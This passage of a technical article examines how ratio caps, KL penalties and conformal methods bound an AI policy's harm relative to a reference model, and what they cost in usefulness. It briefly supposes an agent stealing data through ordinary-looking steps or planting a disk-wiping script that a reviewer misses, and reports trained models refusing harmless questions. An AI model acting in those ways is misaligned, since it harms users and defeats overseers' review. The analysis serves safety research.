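Here ε is the average relative change in the chosen threshold when one data point replaces another, a measure of the procedure's stability. The second term can be large. With α = 5%, M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 14.5%, and keeping the excess over α below one percentage point requires an ε of about 0.01. When the threshold is on the likelihood ratio, a small change in it changes the policy's probabilities by at most a similarly small factor. The proof uses this to show that a stable threshold implies a stable risk.

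The theorem also assumes that the safe policy's average loss is at most α, that some threshold passes the test, and that all the policies can produce the same outputs. The environment must be stationary, meaning that prompts and the consequences of outputs stay as they were when the developer collected the records. Prinster and colleagues allow any existing system to serve as the safe policy if the user accepts its risk, and a user who knows little about it can set α loosely.

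In practice the program approximates some of the quantities in the theorem. It estimates the largest weight from a sample, and when the records come from several rounds with different policies, it treats them all as draws from one mixture. The proof covers the exact weights, which require too much computation.

### Experiments in medicine, data selection and sequence design

The medical experiment tests the new conformal theory but doesn't cap a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered questions from a collection of nearly 5,000, another model split the answers into single claims, and the program dropped claims whose confidence score was below a threshold. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false, which can rise with the threshold because a stricter threshold also removes true claims. At 20 tolerances from 0.5% to 10%, the average loss stayed at or below the tolerance, and the method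 kept at least as many true claims as two earlier methods, often many more.

In the active-learning experiment, a program chose which data points to learn from next. It tended to choose points where its predictions were uncertain, and the researchers had often marked these as violating a constraint. The three datasets covered a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and medical care use, and had between 1,503 and 33,005 records. Starting from 48 points, the capped policy kept violations at the 20% target over ten rounds while its prediction error fell. In some cases the final error was lower than without the cap.

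The last experiment used artificial functions that imitate the design of biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and some combinations of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible. The infeasible share soon rose above 80% without control, but with control it stayed near the chosen tolerance while the designs kept improving. At tolerances above 60%, the results were slightly better than with no control, probably because the program wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences.

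In another test, on a two-dimensional optimisation problem, the capped method kept violations below 40% with similar or better results, while a standard method exceeded 40% at all three settings tried. These results are encouraging about performance under a cap, but a "moderate" limit that allows 60% failures is suitable for laboratory candidates, not for preventing harm. The constraints in the last three tests were also synthetic.

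### Harm compared with doing nothing

*Conformal Policy Control* counts every bad outcome, including those that would have happened anyway. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, count only the harm that a decision causes. Their policy decides who receives a treatment, such as a drug or a conversation with an AI system, and the guarantee is that

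chance that a person receives the treatment and is worse off for it ≤ α.

This differs from a guarantee about average benefit. If a treatment helps 60% of people and harms 40% by the same amount, it improves the average outcome, so a policy that maximises the average would treat everyone.

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so no record shows directly whether the treatment did harm. Jin and Egami instead use a substitute label based on the one outcome they can see. From these labels they compute a conformal p-value, which is small when the data suggest that the treatment won't harm the new person, and they treat the person only if the p-value is at most α. For yes-or-no outcomes in a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds exactly with a finite sample and has no stability term. With ordinary observational data, it holds only in the limit of large samples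 and only if at least one of two statistical models is correct.

This method uses no likelihood ratio, because the safe reference is to leave the person untreated. It suits a single yes-or-no decision with an obvious default. A language model chooses among a vast number of outputs and rarely has a default that is both harmless and useful, so capping a ratio is easier to apply there. The two guarantees share a weakness. A policy that ignored the data and treated a random 5% of people would satisfy Jin and Egami's condition at α = 5%, so the guarantee alone doesn't show that the policy has learned whom to protect.

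### Why a tolerance of a few per cent doesn't cover catastrophes

A tolerance of 5% allows 50,000 harmful outcomes in a million uses. A policy that always did harm on 5% of prompts and never on the others would also comply. Prinster and colleagues state that their guarantee is an average over prompts and over possible sets of calibration records, so a user can infer little from it about any single request.

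A much smaller α requires far more data, because the imaginary record keeps the adjusted risk above zero even if every recorded loss is zero. With n such records and a largest ratio of 100, the adjusted risk is about 100/(n + 100), so a tolerance of 1% needs 9,900 records with zero loss. This is about a third of the 30,000 from the 3/m rule, because an average guarantee is weaker than one with 95% confidence. A tolerance of one in a million needs about 100 million records. The stability term would also have to shrink, since an ε of 0.001 alone allows a risk of one in 1,000.

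Giving a catastrophe a larger loss doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1, a catastrophe has a loss of one million, and the user tolerates an average loss of 0.05. The imaginary record now has a loss of one million, so even the unmodified reference needs about 20 million clean records to pass. If the records contain no catastrophe, reweighting them can't show whether the new policy makes one more likely.

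A developer can limit how much a risk increases even if nobody can measure the risk. Best-of-4 sampling, for example, at most quadruples the reference model's chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever that chance is. If the reference model is already in wide use, the developer has to decide whether to accept up to four times the risk that its users already run.

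## What the limit costs in usefulness

A ratio cap applies to every output, so it limits good outputs as much as harmful ones. Let s be the reference's chance of succeeding at a task and h its chance of doing harm. To keep the policy's chance of harm below a target δ, the developer needs a cap of B = δ/h. The policy's chance of success is then at most

B·s = s·δ/h.

Suppose the reference succeeds once in 10,000 attempts (s = 10⁻⁴) and does harm once in a million (h = 10⁻⁶), and the developer accepts one harm in 1,000 uses (δ = 10⁻³). The cap is 1,000, so the policy can succeed at most 10% of the time. A better score or a better training method can't raise that figure while the cap holds. In the next table, the harm target stays the same and the reference varies.

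| Reference succeeds | Reference does harm | Largest cap | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 million | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The guarantee reduces usefulness only slightly where the reference is much more likely to succeed than to do harm, as on routine work. It is nearly worthless where the two are about equally likely, because a limit that keeps harm below the rate the developer will accept also keeps success below about that rate. This is a serious problem for the most ambitious tasks. If people in the reference data have almost never succeeded at a task, s is tiny, and a policy that reliably succeeds must differ greatly from the reference.

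Loosening the cap doesn't improve the ratio of potential harms to successes. In the main example, h/s is 1/100, so the developer has to allow for one harm per 100 successes at any cap. A cap of 10,000 could make success certain, but harm could then happen 1% of the time. Retrying failed attempts under the tighter cap carries about the same total risk.

The calculation matters most for harmful outputs that look successful, such as a working program with a hidden security flaw. If a filter can identify harmful outputs by their score, it can remove them, and the actual risk will be far below the bound.

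A poor estimate of h also makes the model less useful. With 30,000 clean trials, the developer can show only that h is at most about 10⁻⁴, even if the true value is 10⁻⁶. The cap then has to be 10 instead of 1,000, and the highest possible success rate falls from 10% to 0.1%.

### Reward gained under each limit

The policy with the highest average score is a quantilizer under a ratio cap, a linear reweighting above some threshold under a chi-squared limit, and an exponential reweighting under a KL limit.

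To compare them, let each output's score be its percentile under the reference, so the reference's average score is 0.5. The table shows four policies that all average 0.9. The quantilizer samples from the top fifth of outputs, the linear policy gives zero probability to outputs below the 70th percentile, and the exponential policy has β = 0.1. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of the reference's outputs is harmful and that, in the worst case, the harmful outputs have the highest scores.

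| Policy | Largest ratio | Chi-squared | KL (nats) | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.61 | 0.50% |
| Linear reweighting | 6.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 | 0.67% |
| Exponential reweighting | 10.0 | 4.0 | 1.30 | 0.99% |
| Best-of-9 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 1.31 | 0.90% |

Each of the first three policies has the lowest value in the column for its own limit. Their worst-case harm differs by only a factor of two, so a developer who knows exactly which policy is running loses little by choosing any of them.

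The guarantees from the limits alone differ far more. The guaranteed maximum harm is 0.5% with a cap of 5, 6% with a chi-squared limit of 3.4, and 27% with a KL limit of 1.30 nats.

Suppose the developer requires a guarantee of 0.5% from the limit alone. The ratio cap allows an average percentile of 0.90. The chi-squared limit has to shrink to 0.016, which allows an average of 0.537, and the KL limit to 0.004 nats, which allows 0.526. With KL, the developer gives up more than nine tenths of the gain to get the same guarantee about a rare harm.

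Limits that allow the same success rate can allow very different rates of harm. If the success rate under the trusted distribution is s = 10⁻⁴, a KL limit has to be at least 0.60 nats to allow a 10% success rate. That limit also allows a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution to happen up to 5.9% of the time. The matching chi-squared limit, about 100, allows it up to 1% of the time, and the matching ratio cap allows it up to 0.1% of the time.

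Best-of-n does well in the table partly because the scores are spread evenly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three outputs that have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 gets an average reward of 0.24, and the exponential policy with the same KL divergence gets 0.32. But the exponential policy makes the top output 6.8 times as likely as the reference does, compared with 3.7 times for best-of-4. A quantilizer that caps this ratio at 3.7 gets 0.27, so part of the exponential policy's advantage comes from taking a larger risk.

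### What it costs to compute

If the reference writes the drafts, sampling under a cap of B takes about B drafts for each answer returned, so a cap of 1,000 takes about 1,000 drafts. That may be practical for a short answer. If each draft is a ten-minute run by an agent, one answer takes nearly seven days of running time.

A few hard prompts can account for most of the lost usefulness. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure a model's coverage by the expected number of drafts needed to get a best answer, averaged over prompts. For each prompt, this number is one divided by the model's chance of giving a best answer. If that chance is one half on half the prompts and one in 10,000 on the rest, the average is 5,001 drafts, although half the prompts need only two.

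A stronger model can write the drafts instead, and the program rejects those that would break the cap. In the conformal version of the disk-space example, the sampler accepted 44% of the strong policy's drafts, so it needed about two per answer. This can greatly reduce the compute needed for sampling, but the success rate still cannot exceed B·s.

### Tasks with many steps

Ratios multiply over the steps of a task. If an agent can make each of 100 actions twice as likely as the reference does, it can make the whole sequence 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely. Reading a customer file, compressing it, uploading a file and clearing a log are all ordinary actions for an engineer, but an agent that does them in that order may be stealing data.

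Even a much smaller limit per step can be too loose. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the reference gets each one right with probability 0.9, so it completes the task about 2.7 times in 100,000 attempts. For a policy to always take the right step, the limit must allow a ratio of 1.11 per step, which multiplies to about 37,600 over the whole task. A harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference could then happen up to 3.8% of the time.

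The developer could cap the whole trajectory, meaning the complete sequence of actions. A cap of 1,000 brings the one-in-a-million harm back down to 0.1%, but it also limits success on this task to 2.7%. As with token budgets, the developer can divide the cap among the steps in any way. An even split lets the agent make each action 7% more likely over 100 steps, but only 0.07% more likely over 10,000. The agent could instead double the probability of the right action at about ten difficult steps and follow the reference at the rest, which helps if most steps are easy.

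Another option is to have a person review the work between stages, say after every ten steps, and decide whether to continue. The reference completes a ten-step stage 35% of the time, so a cap of 2.9 per stage is enough for the agent to complete every stage. If the reference's chance of doing harm in the next stage is at most one in 10 million from any state the reviewer approves, the agent's chance is at most 2.9 in 10 million per stage, and about 2.9 in a million over all ten stages. With the review, the risks add up across stages instead of the ratios multiplying.

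This argument depends on the reviewer's judgement. Without it, the agent could use the early stages to reach a state in which even an ordinary next step would be disastrous, for example by planting a script that wipes a disk when someone runs a routine backup. Because the reviewer has to recognise such states, the guarantee no longer covers harms that nobody can detect. Ten five-minute reviews also add 50 minutes to the task, and if the reviewer approves everything, that delay doesn't make the task any safer.

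### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

If the reference succeeds at a task with probability s, any policy that always succeeds must be at least ln(1/s) nats from it in KL divergence. *RL's Razor* proves that filtering the reference's outputs for success gives the closest such policy. For s = 10⁻⁴, that policy is 9.2 nats from the reference and makes every successful output 10,000 times as likely.

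The paper also proves that, in a simplified setting with success-or-failure rewards, reinforcement learning converges to the successful policy closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent, even without a KL penalty. This happens because reinforcement learning reweights outputs the model already produces, while supervised training imitates outputs chosen by someone else, which may be far from anything the model would write.

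Measurements in *Retaining by Doing* fit this pattern. The paper trained two small models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on three tasks. After reinforcement learning, the estimated KL divergence ranged from 0.4 to 4.1 for instruction following and general knowledge, and from 35 to 71 for an arithmetic puzzle. After supervised training on a larger model's answers, it ranged from 9.2 to 1,255.

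These are forward KL divergences, KL(p‖π), which don't limit harm. Even if the reverse divergences were just as small, the lowest figure, 0.4 nats, would allow a one-in-a-million harm to occur up to 4% of the time. In the paper's experiments, removing the KL penalty made little difference to what the models learned or forgot, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. The small distances therefore came mostly from training on the model's own outputs.

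The R² of 0.96 for predicting forgetting from KL divergence came from a small network that classified images of digits. The prediction was less accurate in the language-model experiments in *RL's Razor*, where R² was 0.71.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares a 32-billion-parameter base model, token by token, with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version used *DAPO*, which has no KL penalty, and the other used a more restrictive method called SimpleRL. The next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO version and more than 98% for the SimpleRL version.

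The few changed tokens accounted for the improvement. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model was right 8% of the time. Replacing an average of 38 tokens in each of its answers with the SimpleRL model's choices raised its accuracy above 25%, about the same as the SimpleRL model's own. Replacing 280 tokens with the unpenalised model's choices raised it above 44%. Replacing a similarly small share of the trained models' tokens with the base model's choices brought their accuracy back down to about 8%.

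The probability of a whole answer can still change a great deal. If the unpenalised model made each of those 280 tokens twice as likely, the whole answer would be about 10⁸⁴ times as likely. In *Olmo 3*, the model's answers also grew longer during training, which adds to the total divergence.

Raising accuracy from 8% to 44% doesn't require such large ratios, because it makes correct answers only about five times as likely. If the base model had the same success rate on every problem and a program could recognise correct answers, a policy with a cap of about 5.4 could match the trained model's accuracy. The actual loss of usefulness depends on the problems that the base model almost never solves.

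### Could the base model have found the same answers?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them better at finding solutions they could already produce. If it only improves the search, capped sampling can in principle match its results with enough drafts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base and trained models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

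Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger one added new kinds of solution.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that trained models solved some problems that their base models could not, but failed on a larger number that the base models could solve. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the trained models still solved 93% to 99% of the problems that the base models could solve. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, a trained model solved 28% of the questions in one attempt and the base model 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved 30% and the base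 model 40%.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives evidence that training can extend a model's reasoning capacity. Ordinary reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem if every attempt fails. The paper's method adds a little guidance from a teacher on problems just beyond the model's reach, so that some attempts succeed and training can reinforce them. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding about training without a teacher, because the teacher supplies steps that the base model would rarely take.

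A ratio cap limits how often a policy can solve a problem to a fixed multiple of how often the reference solves it. It isn't enough that the reference could produce the answer, because a language model gives nearly every text some probability. If the reference is a base model that fails a problem in all 1,024 attempts, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.3%. A policy with a cap of 16 would then solve the problem less than 5% of the time.

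The evidence comes mainly from open models with at most 32 billion parameters and from problems with known answers. It suggests that moderate caps would preserve much of what training achieved in those experiments. For far stronger systems that solve problems no person has solved, the reference could succeed too rarely for any cap to be useful.

### Weak penalties and moving references

Developers usually add a KL penalty to stabilize training, and they often choose one far too weak to guarantee anything about harm. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty and that a weight of only 0.0001 prevented this. For rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy at that weight could make an output up to e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as it is under the reference model.

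*APO* (2025) trained a model to reason about images. Removing the penalty for moving away from the reference model sped up progress at first, but reasoning later declined as the model drifted and forgot earlier knowledge. The penalised model improved more slowly but steadily, and did better on general benchmarks. *ARMOR* describes a similar late failure, in which the training reward keeps rising while accuracy on new problems collapses. Staying close to the reference can therefore help usefulness too, at least in long training runs.

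Comparisons between published methods are weak evidence of how much the penalty itself reduces performance. In *Sparse but Critical*, the unpenalised model scored 45% on AIME 2024 and the SimpleRL model scored 26%, but the two methods also differed in their training data and in how much they limited each update.

A fixed reference hinders large improvements. Take a task where the reference succeeds with probability s = 10⁻⁴ and success earns a reward of 1. The optimal penalised policy succeeds 90% of the time only if β is below about 0.088, and it then makes each success 9,000 times as likely as the reference does. Huang and colleagues argue more generally that the penalty has to shrink in proportion to the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept.

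They also prove that a penalty this weak may not stop training from moving away from the best answers. In their example, the base model gives a best answer at least one time in six. Training first shifts probability towards answers with partial reward, so the average reward rises while the best answer becomes exponentially unlikely. Recovery can then take exponentially many steps. This happens at any penalty strength, even with exact updates.

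One solution is to periodically reset the reference to the latest policy and use a stronger penalty within each stage. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses such resets to keep long training runs stable. But resetting removes the fixed reference that a safety guarantee needs.

### Staying close also preserves faults

A penalty for distance also discourages changes that would make the model safer. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to resist jailbreaks by rewarding confident answers. The models were usually more confident when refusing a harmful request than when complying, so the reward favoured refusals without anyone having to label the answers. The researchers then varied the weight β of the KL penalty.

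| β | Attacks resisted | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.6% | Not the main cost at this setting |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | Best general scores |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | Maintained |
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | Reasoning score fell 5.6 points, coding score 3.7 |

With the strongest penalty for moving away from the starting model, 6.4% of attacks succeeded, about 21 times as many as with the weakest, because staying close preserved part of the model's vulnerability. With the weakest penalty, the model's other abilities got worse, which Shen and colleagues attribute to overfitting to refusals. They also saw models occasionally refuse harmless questions as training went on. A model that refused every request would resist every attack, so the resistance rate alone overstates the benefit of a weak penalty.

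A ratio cap doesn't have to preserve a fault in this way, because it limits only increases in probability. If a fraction h of outputs is harmful, a policy that removes them all has to make the others 1/(1 − h) times as likely. Before training, 15.7% of attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the study, so a cap of 1.19 would allow the policy to remove all of those failures. A fault present in 99% of outputs would need a cap of 100. In both cases, the developer still needs a score or filter that can recognise the fault.
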